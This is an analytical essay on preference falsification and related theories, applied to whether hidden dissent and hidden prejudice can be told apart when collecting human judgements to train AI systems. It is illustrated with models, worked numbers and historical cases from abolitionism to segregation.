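# Hidden dissent and hidden prejudice: can the way a view is concealed show whether AI should learn from it?

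## How views come to be hidden, and why this matters for AI

People sometimes hide political, moral or religious views because voicing them could lose them a friendship, a job or, in some places, their freedom or their life. Opponents of slavery, atheists and supporters of gay rights have all hidden their convictions, and racists hide theirs where open racism brings disgrace. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied such concealment for decades, often to explain why public opinion can look stable and then change very quickly. It now also matters to developers of artificial intelligence, who collect large numbers of people's judgements and use them to decide how their systems should behave. Developers who collect only what people say openly may miss justified objections that nobody dares to make, but looking for hidden views may also turn up a good deal of bigotry. People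 disagree about whether anything about the concealment itself distinguishes dissent from prejudice.

### Private and public preferences

The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Timur Kuran. A person's public preference is the one she conveys to others, and her private preference is the one she would express without social pressure. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes these definitions from Kuran's 1995 book. Kuran's earlier *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) defines the private preference more concretely, as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. "Preference" is used loosely here to include beliefs and moral judgements as well as wants.

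In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran gives the everyday example of a dinner guest who thinks the food is bland but tells the host how good it is. The stakes are higher in his political examples. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. Kuran suggests that the revolution came as a surprise because Iranians who had come to dislike their government hid it while the opposition looked weak, so even Khomeini could not see how much support he had. This explanation is hard to check because nobody held a secret ballot in Iran in 1977 and, as Kuran acknowledges, some of those who joined the opposition late may have changed their minds along the way.

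People can falsify a preference by publicly supporting a view they don't hold, as well as by staying silent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed Kuran's book for The New Republic, gives the example of the Soviet Writers' Union, whose members voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for writing *Doctor Zhivago* although they widely admired both him and the novel. Each vote concealed one writer's opinion and added a little to the pressure on the next writer. The state had frightening powers, but on Kuran's account it lacked the resources to control everyone by terror, and much of the pressure came from colleagues and neighbours. A sanction here means any penalty for voicing a view, whoever imposes it, from a cold look to loss of work, prison or death.

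Sunstein thinks it is too simple to treat the private preference as real and the public one as a mask. A racist may have picked up his private views from his family or his town without ever thinking them through. If he is also ashamed of them, what he says in public may be closer to what he believes is right. Kuran holds that social pressure can also change what people privately believe. Someone who believes that girls should go to school, in a place where everyone finds the idea offensive, may in time drop the belief because holding it is so uncomfortable, and the next generation may never come across it. A secret ballot there would then show little support for girls' schooling, and the votes would be sincere. So asking people in private removes the current pressure on their answers but does not undo the effect of past pressure on their beliefs.

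### Fear of isolation and mistakes about other people

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 article *The Spiral of Silence* gives the best-known account of how a view disappears from public talk. Noelle-Neumann, who directed a polling institute in West Germany, assumed that most people fear isolation more than being wrong, and so watch which opinions are gaining ground. People who feel their side is winning speak up, and people who feel it is losing go quiet. Their silence makes the losing side look smaller than it is, which silences more of its members. To test this, she asked people to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would join a conversation about a controversial subject. In August 1972 she compared two groups who both expected West Germany to become socialist. Of the 229 people who welcomed the prospect, 53 per cent were willing to discuss it with other passengers, compared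 with 28 per cent of the 388 who saw it as a danger, even though the second group was much larger. Two clear minorities did not fit the pattern. Opponents of the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and admirers of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can reduce a faction to a hard core who no longer care what others think.

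Asking people to imagine a train journey shows what they think they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Later research modestly supports the theory. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of .10 between people's sense of the opinion around them and their willingness to express political views. That accounts for about one per cent of the variation in who speaks. The correlation rose to .34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which are those they meet in their own lives. This still leaves most of the variation unexplained, but one would expect a stronger effect among people whose company is hard to replace. Critics also object that the theory relies too heavily on one motive, the fear of isolation, according to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, a university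 summary of the theory. A clerk, for example, might keep quiet only because she wants to keep her job.

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what most other people privately think. The social psychologists Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz brought the term into print in 1931. The standard example today is drinking at American universities. A student dislikes how much everyone drinks but says nothing and holds a cup like the rest. She sees other students doing the same and concludes that they are comfortable with the drinking and she is the only one who isn't. They draw the same conclusion from watching her. A norm can survive this way with few real supporters, because people go along with what they wrongly believe most others support.

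The spiral of silence and pluralistic ignorance often occur together, but the spiral is a process driven by fear, while pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what other people think, whatever its cause. Fear can silence someone who judges others' views correctly, like a lone atheist in a devout village who knows that nobody around him agrees. People can also misjudge one another without being afraid, simply because some kinds of behaviour are easier to see than others. The difference matters in practice because publishing an honest survey could free the students by showing them that others share their view, but would only confirm to the atheist that he was right to keep quiet.

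### How people's judgements shape an AI system

Preference elicitation means collecting people's judgements, through ratings, votes, surveys or conversation, to decide how an AI system should behave. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use on the language models behind chatbots. After its first training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently give helpful or decent answers. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could apply, so developers rely on people's judgements.

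The developer has the model write two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. (Some developers ask for ratings on a scale instead.) Once there are many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer a score, *r*, and the usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer B to answer A depends only on the gap between their scores:

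P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that people choose B is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent when B scores 1 point higher and about 88 per cent when B scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Then the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so a small gap in scores changes the system much less than a large one.

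Some variants skip the reward model and adjust the system directly from the comparisons. Some developers also have another AI model do much of the comparing, guided by written principles. Human judgement is still involved, if only in choosing the principles.

All of this training relies on recorded choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people compare two answers on a sensitive subject, and that 40 privately prefer A and 60 prefer B. If they all choose as they would in a secret ballot, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4 in B's favour. Now suppose that 30 of the 40 who prefer A pick B because they don't want to be on record as choosing A. The recorded split becomes 10 to 90, the gap grows to about 2.2, and training pushes the system towards B much harder than the group's private views would justify. The data would look the same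 if 90 people had sincerely preferred B.

People who rate AI answers often have nothing to hide or fear. Many comparisons are about whether a summary is accurate or a piece of code runs, and a person alone at a screen may feel freer than someone speaking in company. But raters commonly work for pay, through accounts that an employer can trace, and their answers are often checked against those of other raters, so an unusual opinion can look like careless work. Ordinary users who click on a thumbs-up may well suspect that the company keeps the conversation. Rating online may also protect people less than one would think, since *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* found the link between perceived opinion and speaking out to be no weaker online than offline. Sunstein mentions survey research in which the interviewer's race substantially changed people's answers, and an interviewer has far less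 power over a respondent than an employer has over a rater.

Student essays may be a closer comparison, since they are also graded. Econlib reports on confidential interviews that Northwestern University researchers held with 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan. Of these students, 88 per cent said they had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to get on socially or academically, and more than 80 per cent said they had handed in classwork that misrepresented their views to suit a professor. It would be a mistake to rely on the exact figures. The question about pretending asked whether students had "ever" done it, so a single occasion was enough for a yes, and a student who confesses to an interviewer may again be giving the answer that seems welcome. The figures also don't measure how often paid raters misstate their views, which could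 be much less often. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a judgement expresses a private preference when someone else will see and assess it. Ratings are better understood as public preferences, though how exposed raters are depends on how the developer collects the ratings.

### Looking behind the public answer

A developer who worries about this can collect answers anonymously or ask questions in a way that conceals each person's reply. The answers should then be closer to those of a secret ballot. But these methods protect everyone who hides a view, including both feminists and admirers of Hitler. Sunstein thinks something has gone wrong in the Eastern European countries where people could not criticise communism, and in the many places where a person cannot comfortably endorse feminism. He also notes that in most places people feel a good deal of pressure not to defend Hitler, and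 he sees little reason to regret that. Using only public answers isn't neutral either, because it builds into the system whatever views the sanctions of the time and place favour.

Part of the difficulty eases if we distinguish surfacing a view, which means learning that people hold it, from serving it, which means letting it shape what the system does. If an anonymous survey showed that a fifth of a chatbot's users privately believe women should not work outside the home, the developer could publish the figure, or prepare the chatbot to discuss the belief with those who hold it and to help women whose families hold it. It could do so without making the chatbot discourage women from applying for jobs. Sunstein gives a reason for wanting even ugly views in the open: barriers to honest speech insult people's autonomy and damage a society's ability to deliberate and to criticise itself. This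 reason supports surfacing such views, but it does not follow that anyone should act on them.

The standard training procedure does not separate collecting a preference from acting on it. A rater's choice goes into the data, the reward model learns from it, and the system's behavior shifts toward that preference to some degree. A developer who wants to learn about hidden views without acting on all of them therefore needs a rule for deciding which ones should influence the system.

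One candidate is a concealment criterion, a rule that sorts hidden views by why or how people hide them. Such a rule might give weight to a view that people conceal for fear of prison and ignore one that they conceal out of shame. The developer would have to judge only facts about the hiding, not who is right about religion, sex or race. The alternative is a content criterion, which sorts views by what their holders believe or demand, whether or not anyone hides them. A developer might, for example, refuse to serve any view that denies a group equal standing. Somebody then has to choose that standard and defend it to those who reject it, which many developers would like to avoid. Sunstein partly supports judging views by content, since he holds that one cannot judge the pressure behind preference falsification without asking what it stigmatises. A concealment criterion could spare developers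 that question only if people hide dissent and prejudice for different reasons or in different ways.

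## The argument that one mechanism hides both

Several social scientists have used a single theory to explain why people hide both dissent and prejudice. The sameness argument takes its premises from their work, and it would rule out every criterion that uses how a view is concealed to decide whether AI should learn from it. The argument below is a reconstruction, since the premises come from different writers and none of them draws the conclusion.

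1. People hide a view when they expect that voicing it will cost them more than speaking their mind is worth to them.
2. The cost they expect depends on how harshly others punish the view, how few people seem to share it and what listeners will conclude about anyone who voices it. It does not depend on whether the view is true or decent.
3. Abolitionists, atheists, supporters of gay rights and racists have all hidden their views for these reasons.
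4. So the same mechanism hides dissent and prejudice.
5. A rule that looks only at why or how people hide a view can separate dissent from prejudice only if people hide the two differently.

Conclusion: no such rule can separate dissent worth hearing from prejudice.

The argument covers only views that people really hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often express no genuine preference, and in those cases there is no hidden view to find. The argument also matters only if someone has to decide which views AI should learn from. *Position* (2026) argues that AI developers already accept, in practice, that they should keep some aggregate human preferences out of their systems.

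### Who holds the premises

Kuran proposed the idea that people weigh what they would lose by speaking against what they would gain. He distinguishes what a person gets from an outcome itself (intrinsic utility), what she gains or loses in reputation (reputational utility) and the satisfaction of saying what she thinks (expressive utility). He uses these to explain why communism lasted in Eastern Europe, why the caste system survived in India and why affirmative action spread in the United States although, in his view, it was unwanted. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he added the examples of a gay person who stays in the closet and a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be Christian for fear of the Inquisition.

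Writing for Good Authority shortly after Donald Trump's election in 2016, the political scientist Henry Farrell called preference falsification a "value neutral" notion, one that applies whatever the merits of the hidden view, and used it to explain racists' behavior. He argued that open racism had become so unacceptable in American public life that racists had selfish reasons to keep quiet or to pretend they held other views. Trump's victory suggested to them that more people shared their beliefs than they had thought, and that they would suffer less for expressing them. Farrell offered this as a plausible explanation for reports of a surge in racist incidents, but acknowledged that nobody knew for certain. The reports covered only a few days, and some of the people responsible may never have hidden their views.

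Sunstein also applies the idea to very different causes. The abstract of *Unleashed* (Sunstein, 2018) says that weaker norms release hidden preferences, but also that new norms can create preferences nobody had before. It says this helps to explain protest, veganism, white nationalism and public religious expression, among other practices. In *Preference Falsification* (2025), he attributes the surprise of the Arab Spring and of the elections of Barack Obama and Trump partly to hidden preferences.

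Kuran and Farrell disagree about what Americans were hiding, which helps the sameness argument more than their agreement does. Kuran thinks that people who privately opposed affirmative action kept quiet because others would call them racists or traitors to the cause. Farrell thinks that what some call political correctness may be a mostly benign set of norms that stops people from expressing actual racism. Both of them could accept the same facts about who kept quiet and what they feared, and they would still disagree about whether the silence concealed reasonable dissent or prejudice. (The facts themselves are shaky. Sunstein objected in his review of Kuran that many opponents of affirmative action, black and white, had been vocal for a long time.)

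### When a person speaks

A simple rule with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Let e be the satisfaction a person gets from speaking her mind, s the sanction she would suffer if her listeners all disagreed with her, and p the share of them who she thinks agree. If only those who disagree punish her, she expects to lose s(1 − p), so she speaks when

e > s(1 − p)

Suppose that e is 3 and s is 5. If she thinks a fifth of her listeners agree with her, she expects a sanction of 5 × 0.8 = 4 and stays silent. If she thinks half of them agree, she expects a sanction of 2.5 and speaks. She switches at p = 0.4, so an election or a survey that moves her estimate from 0.35 to 0.45 is enough to make her talk, even though her beliefs about the subject haven't changed. She would also speak with p still at 0.2 if the sanction s fell below 3.75.

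In Farrell's explanation of what Trump's victory did for racists, p goes up and s goes down. Kuran told Mounk that there is "safety in numbers", and his account of revolutions relies mainly on p. The first people to criticise a regime can't tell whether anyone will follow them. Sunstein compares the process to a traffic light. It goes from red to yellow when people see that others agree with them and that they will face less disapproval than they expected. It goes green when the penalty disappears or turns into a reward. As an example, he says that a number of people told him in early 2025 that they had never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until then. In the rule, a reward is a negative s. If the reward is large enough, some people will presumably profess a view they never held.

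The rule crudely assumes that everyone who says a particular thing faces the same sanction. Real listeners try to work out what else the speaker believes, and they often punish her for what they infer.

### What listeners infer about the speaker

The economist Glenn Loury argues in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) that people listening to a political speech ask both whether it is true and what type of person would say it. He thinks the second question is sensible because a speaker who doesn't share their aims may be trying to manipulate them, and his words may be the best evidence they have of what he wants.

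Loury's central argument assumes that a community excludes people who offend its values, and that the members most faithful to those values are generally also the ones who most want to stay in good standing. Someone who says an offensive thing is therefore less likely than the average member to be faithful, because faithful members have more to lose by saying it. Faithful members who disagree with the community on a single point can see how others would interpret them, so they keep quiet. The remaining speakers are people who really do reject the community's values, which makes the listeners' inference more accurate than before. Loury compares moderates, who "hoard" their opinions while zealots voice theirs, to people who hoard good coins and leave bad money in circulation, as Gresham's law describes.

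One of Loury's examples comes from the 1980s, when American students were demanding that universities sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. A university president who hated apartheid might still have doubted that selling the shares would help anyone. But he would also have minded more than most if students thought him an obstructionist, so he had more reason to give in early. As presidents like him gave in, those who held out were increasingly people with little sympathy for the cause, and opposing divestment became a fairly good sign of not caring about apartheid. Loury describes the same process in the McCarthy years, with the politics reversed. Anti-communists who objected to the way Congress was hunting for communists kept quiet for fear of being taken for sympathisers, so the remaining protesters were more likely to be sympathisers.

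Loury reasons from these cases without measurements. Nobody counted the presidents who privately doubted divestment, and he acknowledges that several prominent liberals opposed it openly. He also describes a case that does not quite fit. In November 1988, Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht that described matter-of-factly how attractive many Germans had found Hitler. He had to resign, although he was a well-known opponent of Nazism and a firm supporter of Israel, and nobody accused him of antisemitism. Loury suggests that some people may have wanted to punish him for sounding like a Nazi so that real neo-Nazis would not feel freer to speak. If so, a community can punish a statement even when it draws no bad conclusion about the speaker.

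Loury returned to the theory in a 2026 lecture, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*. He said there that moderate views are "priced out" of public debate, and he applied the theory to both sides of the argument over Gaza. A legal scholar who doubts that Israel's actions meet the definition of genocide may fear that colleagues will see them as an apologist for atrocity, and one who thinks they do may fear accusations of antisemitism. Loury calls self-censorship "a structural phenomenon" and denies that it is mainly a failing of the left.

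Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) models part of this mathematically. An adviser tells a policy maker whether affirmative action is a good policy. She may be honest, or she may be a racist who will advise against it whatever the evidence shows. Suppose 80 advisers in 100 are honest and the evidence is equally likely to point either way. If the honest advisers report what they find, 40 of them advise against the policy, and so do all 20 racists. A policy maker who hears advice against it should therefore lower his confidence that the adviser is honest from 80 per cent to 67 per cent (40 out of 60). If honest advisers read the evidence correctly three times in four, and her advice turns out to be correct, his confidence should recover only to 75 per cent.

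So an honest adviser who wants people to listen to her in future has a reason to recommend a policy she thinks is a mistake. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her future influence, the policy maker learns nothing from her advice, even when she sincerely supports the policy, because he knows that advisers will endorse it whatever they think. The same pressure can also help him, because it leads racist advisers to give less biased advice. Whether he gains or loses depends on which effect is larger.

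### Why moderates drop out

Morris has only two types of adviser. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, let people vary by degrees, which makes it easier to see what happens to moderates. In their model each citizen has a view about what some change would be worth to society, w, and a personal taste for the change, t, which they call her type. She compares a benefit with a cost:

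benefit of speaking = β(w + t)

cost of speaking = γ(average t of those who speak − average t of everyone)

Here β measures how much people value expressing their view and γ how much they mind looking extreme. Everyone whose type is above a threshold speaks, and everyone below it stays silent. There is exactly one such threshold if β is larger than γ and the distribution of types meets a standard technical condition.

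Suppose that types are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that w is −3, β is 1 and γ is 0.8. (These numbers are invented, and the model itself allows types of any size.) Everyone with a type above 3 privately favours the change, which is 70 per cent of citizens. But the threshold for speaking is 5, because at that type the benefit equals the cost. A citizen of type 5 gets a benefit of 5 − 3 = 2. If everyone above her speaks, the average speaker has a type of 7.5, so her cost is 0.8 × (7.5 − 5) = 2. Citizens between 3 and 5, a fifth of the population, are the most moderate supporters of the change, and they say nothing. The average type is therefore higher among speakers (7.5) than among all supporters (6.5). Listeners can be correct that the speakers are rather extreme and still be wrong to think the same of all supporters.

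Suppose a credible study raises w to −2.4. If the audience doesn't know that the citizens have seen it, the cost of speaking stays at 2 and the threshold falls to 4.4. If the audience does know, it expects more moderates among the speakers and judges all of them less harshly, so the cost drops to 1.6 and the threshold to 4. The study then gives the citizens what Bursztyn and colleagues call social cover, a publicly visible reason that lets a person voice a stigmatised view without looking like an extremist. In their experiments, social cover made liberals more willing to oppose defunding the police and conservatives more willing to support mass deportation.

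The audience that matters in this model is the people who pay attention and judge the speaker, and they may be a minority. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which only a quarter of Democrats wanted to reduce police spending in their area. Yet in their own survey, 80 per cent of Democrats expected a strong or significant backlash if they opposed defunding the police on social media. A common view can still be risky to voice, so p in the simple rule has to mean agreement among the people who will judge the speaker.

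None of these models has a term for whether the view is a good one. Under the speaking rule, someone who thinks slavery is wrong and someone who thinks the races should live apart speak or keep quiet at the same point if e, s and p are the same. In the model of Bursztyn and colleagues, the type t could measure hatred of slavery, with abolition as the change, or hatred of a minority, with its expulsion as the change. The threshold would be 5 in both cases. Morris suggests several examples for his own model, including a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba and a supervisor, possibly sexist, who recommends a man for a larger share of the salary budget. *Acceptable Discourse* presents another model, in which unpopular opinions make listeners think badly of a speaker's values, and applies it both to norms against criticising one's country and to norms that keep racist opinions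 hidden.

Sorting views by how they are concealed is also difficult because Morris's honest adviser and his racist adviser would give the same advice, and the same fear would discourage both from giving it. An anonymous survey might get both to answer, but their answers would be identical.

### What a shared mechanism leaves open

The models show that the same mechanism can hide both dissent and prejudice. They don't show that each reason for hiding, or each manner of hiding, is equally common in both. The quantities in the speaking rule may differ from one kind of view to another. Perhaps most hidden dissenters keep quiet because s is enormous, as it is where the penalty is prison, while most hidden racists keep quiet because e is small and they can do without saying what they think. Both groups would then be following the same rule, but someone who learned that people were hiding a view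 for fear of prison would have some reason to think it was dissent. Similarly, the same reflex produces the cough of a cold and the cough of tuberculosis, but a cough that has lasted for weeks gives a doctor some reason to suspect tuberculosis.

How much a feature of concealment tells us depends on how common it is among each kind of view. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation, in terms of the odds that a hidden view is dissent:

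odds after seeing the feature = odds before × (rate among hidden dissent ÷ rate among hidden prejudice)

A feature of how views are concealed helps distinguish dissent from prejudice unless it marks both at the same rate. Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 hidden views, of which 100 are dissent worth surfacing and 900 are prejudice. Some feature, such as fear of prison, marks 60 per cent of the dissent and 20 per cent of the prejudice. That is 60 dissenting views and 180 prejudiced ones, so a marked view has a 25 per cent chance of being dissent, compared with 10 per cent for all the hidden views. If the feature marked 60 per cent of both, it would mark 60 dissenting views and 540 prejudiced ones, and the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

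Three quarters of the marked views in this example are prejudices, and the developer would miss 40 of the 100 pieces of dissent. The feature might be good enough for deciding which views to look at first, but it would be a bad basis for letting the marked views shape a chatbot's behaviour. For a marked view to have a 50 per cent chance of being dissent, the feature would have to be nine times as common among dissent as among prejudice. A view with two features that were each three times as common among dissent would have the same chance, if the features occurred independently of each other within each group. They often won't, since people who fear prison are also more likely to meet in secret.

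The sameness argument therefore needs a stronger premise than a shared mechanism, namely that every feature of why or how people hide their views is equally common in hidden dissent and hidden prejudice. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because a single dependable difference would refute it. A defender could make the weaker claim that no feature differs by enough, and in the same direction across times and places, for a developer to rely on it.

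Kuran's account of Turkey shows how the side that hides its views might change. He told Mounk that secularist governments repressed Islam for decades from the 1920s, and that the hidden resentment of the devout helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power at the start of this century. Erdoğan's movement then became repressive itself, and Kuran says that movements like it can make other people hide their preferences. A rule that gave weight to whatever people hid from the government would have favoured the devout in one period and their secular opponents in another. It might have been right both times, if both had a fair complaint, but it would also have favoured any other group out of power, including one that wanted to persecute people.

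The stronger premise is an empirical claim. Historical comparison could show whether abolitionists, atheists, supporters of gay rights and racists feared different things or hid their views in different ways. Experiments could show whether anonymity or social cover brings out one kind of view more than another. Both kinds of research need figures for both dissenters and prejudiced people, because finding that many abolitionists feared violence doesn't help without knowing how many hidden racists did too. They also need to include dissent that failed, which is difficult because historians know most about the causes that won. Before researchers can work out either rate, they have to sort the views in their sample into dissent and prejudice, and they can only do that by looking at the views' content.

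## Abolitionists, atheists, supporters of gay rights and racists compared

The third premise of the sameness argument is that punishment, apparent rarity and fear hid abolitionism, atheism, support for gay rights and racism alike. Testing this historical claim requires knowing, for each view, what the punishment was and who imposed it, how rare the view seemed, and what its holders feared.

### Abolitionists

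In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted pamphlets to prominent white southerners. On the night of 29 July a group of men forced a window at the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, and carried off the sacks of pamphlets. The next night they burned them, along with effigies of three abolitionists, in front of 2,000 people. The historian Richard John, who described the raid on the American history programme BackStory, estimates that the crowd was equal to about a seventh of the city's white population.

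The federal government largely took the mob's side. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, refused to rebuke the Charleston postmaster for holding back antislavery papers. According to the Zinn Education Project, he wrote that postal officials had a "higher" obligation to their communities than to the laws. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to punish anyone who posted "incendiary" publications to the South. Congress passed no such law, but some southern states already had one. Kendall defended their "heavy penalties" in a report that Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint in *The Post-Office Controversy*. Under an 1830 North Carolina statute, a court could order someone whipped and imprisoned for circulating such papers, and a second offence carried the death penalty.

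In the free states, the danger to abolitionists came from mobs. Elijah Lovejoy, a Presbyterian minister, edited an antislavery newspaper in Alton, Illinois, where no law forbade it. Mobs destroyed his printing presses, and in November 1837 a mob shot him dead as he defended a new one. No court convicted anyone of killing him.

The best-known abolitionists, such as Lovejoy and William Lloyd Garrison, are poor examples of preference falsification because they stated their views openly, as did the many thousands of people who signed antislavery petitions. Antislavery whites in the slave states are better examples. In 1856 Benjamin Hedrick, who taught chemistry at the University of North Carolina, admitted when asked that he would vote for John Frémont, the presidential candidate who opposed the spread of slavery. A newspaper attacked him, students burned his effigy and the university dismissed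 him. Any colleagues who agreed with him could see how they might be punished for saying so.

Enslaved people had more to hide and fear. In his 1845 autobiography, Frederick Douglass describes an enslaved man who met his owner on the road, did not recognise him, and told him truthfully that his master treated him badly. A few weeks later the owner sold him to a trader from Georgia. Douglass says this is why slaves almost always called their masters kind when asked about them.

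Jackson presented abolitionism as rare, telling Congress that "no respectable portion" of Americans could feel anything but regret at what the abolitionists were doing. He had an interest in saying so, but organised abolitionists really were few. Their national society claimed about 250,000 members in 1838, less than 2 per cent of the population. Opposition to slavery looked rare partly because nobody in authority counted the opinions of some two and a half million enslaved people.

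Hidden opposition to slavery could also be prejudiced. Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, published *The Impending Crisis of the South* in New York in 1857. He attacked slavery mainly for impoverishing white people who owned no slaves, and he wanted Black people removed from the country. In 1860 a North Carolina court convicted a preacher, Daniel Worth, of circulating the book. Someone who secretly agreed with all of it would have held a view that combined dissent with prejudice, and fear of the same law would have kept him quiet about both.

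### Atheists

Thomas Aikenhead, a student in Edinburgh aged about twenty, told his friends that theology was badly invented nonsense. They testified against him, and the Scottish authorities hanged him for blasphemy in January 1697. He had recanted and begged for mercy, but the Church of Scotland's General Assembly was pressing for strict enforcement of the laws against impiety. Historians still disagree about whether he was an atheist in the modern sense, since some remarks that witnesses reported suggest he believed God and nature were the same thing. His judges didn't need to settle that question to convict him of blasphemy. His execution showed people with real doubts about religion that they could be hanged for what they told their friends.

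Jean Meslier was more careful. He served as a Catholic priest in the French village of Étrépigny for about forty years and, at his death in 1729, left a long manuscript telling his parishioners that all religions were false. He explained that he had not wanted to expose himself in his lifetime to the anger of priests and the cruelty of rulers. Meslier fits Kuran's definition almost perfectly, because by saying Mass every week he publicly supported a belief he privately rejected.

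Meslier could not have known how many people shared his atheism. In 1623 the friar Marin Mersenne claimed that there were 50,000 atheists in Paris, though he had no way to check. Atheism could therefore look common to a worried clergyman even though each atheist knew of hardly any others. Mersenne's figure would have emboldened an atheist only if he believed it and thought that some of the people he talked to might be among the 50,000.

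### Supporters of gay rights

In April 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower signed an order that listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for keeping someone out of federal employment. Dismissals had already begun, and historians usually estimate that thousands of gay men and lesbians lost federal jobs. Officials said that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees, although the threat of dismissal was a large part of what made those employees vulnerable to blackmail.

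These employees were hiding an identity, which is different from hiding a conviction. A gay clerk in the State Department in 1953 might have agreed with the psychiatrists of the day that he was ill. He would then have had a secret but no dissenting view about how the government should treat him. A married colleague might have thought the dismissals unjust and kept quiet. The colleague is the better example for the sameness argument, which concerns convictions. But both risked the same sanction, because anyone who defended gay people could be suspected of being gay. Loury's account of what listeners infer about a speaker describes this well.

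The Mattachine Society, which Harry Hay and a few friends founded in Los Angeles in 1950, combined the identity with the conviction. Its founders held that homosexuals were an oppressed minority, and they organised in secret cells. Hay later recalled collecting signatures that summer for a petition against the Korean War, on beaches popular with gay men. Hundreds signed, but none would commit to attending a discussion about homosexuality. If he remembered correctly, these men would risk being taken for communists in the year Joseph McCarthy became famous, but were too frightened to discuss their own position. In 1953 many newer members rejected the founders' politics and took over the society, so members who shared an identity did not all share the founders' conviction.

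Sometimes the state punished the belief directly. In 1954 the Los Angeles postmaster refused to deliver an issue of *ONE*, a magazine that former Mattachine members had helped start, calling it obscene. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 1958. Support for gay rights seemed rare because it was rare. As late as 1973, about seven in ten Americans in the General Social Survey said that sex between adults of the same sex was always wrong.

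### Racists, and the people who disagreed with them

For much of American history, racists had little reason to hide. In 1948 Strom Thurmond ran for president on an openly segregationist platform and carried four southern states. Kristof's *A history of white delusion* cites a 1963 survey in which 45 per cent of white Americans said they would object if a family member invited a Black person to dinner. White opponents of segregation had reason to be careful. In April 1963 William Moore, a white postman from Baltimore, set out to walk through Alabama to Mississippi wearing a sign against segregation, and was shot dead on the road.

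Since then the two sides have switched which one hides its views, which makes race the best test of the sameness argument. In the other three cases, dissent might be hidden differently from prejudice only because the two arise in different countries and centuries. On race, people in one country hid opposite answers to the same question within a single lifetime.

The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman provided the main evidence for the earlier period in a 1975 article, which used a national survey from 1968. The codebooks of the American National Election Studies contain the survey questions. Interviewers asked whether respondents favoured desegregation, strict segregation or something in between (*VAR CF0815 DOES R FAVOR SEGREGATION*). They also asked how many white people "in this area" favoured strict segregation, with answers ranging from all to none (*VAR CF0820 DO MOST WHITES FAVOR SEGREGATION*,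 Mebane 2003). O'Gorman found that most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for segregation. In the figures usually quoted from his work, 18 per cent of whites favoured it but 47 per cent believed that most whites did.

Some of that 47 per cent may have been right, because the second question was about the respondent's own area. Segregationists were concentrated in the South, and a white person in rural Mississippi could correctly say that most of their neighbours were segregationists. But they could not all have been right. If 18 per cent of whites were segregationists, no more than 36 per cent of whites could have lived in areas where segregationists formed a majority, however they were distributed. At least 11 per cent of whites were therefore mistaken, and the true figure must have been much higher, since people are never distributed so neatly.

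The 18 per cent may understate support for segregation. People gave their answers to an interviewer, and some segregationists may already have been embarrassed to say what they thought. Some respondents chose "something in between", and their neighbours might reasonably have counted many of them as supporters of segregation. In March 1968 the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset claimed that over 40 per cent of white Americans approved of the racist views of George Wallace, then running for president, according to JTA's *Adl-sponsored Study Finds Laity Reject Church Stand Against Prejudice* (1968). The two figures are compatible, because people can approve of a politician's views without wanting strict segregation. But if racism is defined more loosely, whites overestimated how common it was among other whites by less.

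Sniderman and Tetlock (1986) report in *Symbolic Racism* that intolerant whites overestimated how many people agreed with them, while tolerant whites underestimated it. The speaking rule can illustrate the effect, using the earlier invented values of 3 for the satisfaction of speaking and 5 for the sanction. Suppose everyone believes that 70 per cent of the neighbours are segregationists. An opponent of segregation then expects a sanction of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 and stays silent, while a segregationist expects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and speaks. If a survey showed them both that the true figure was 18 per cent, the opponent would expect only 0.9 and speak, and the segregationist would expect 4.1 and fall silent, even though neither had changed their view of segregation.

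O'Gorman measured what people believed about their neighbours, not whether they kept quiet, so we can only infer that they voiced less opposition than they felt. Older research supports this inference. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes Katz and Allport's survey of white fraternity members, most of whom said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to exclude them because they believed most other members objected. These students acted against a decent private preference, just as a secret racist today might vote for a diversity policy despite being prejudiced.

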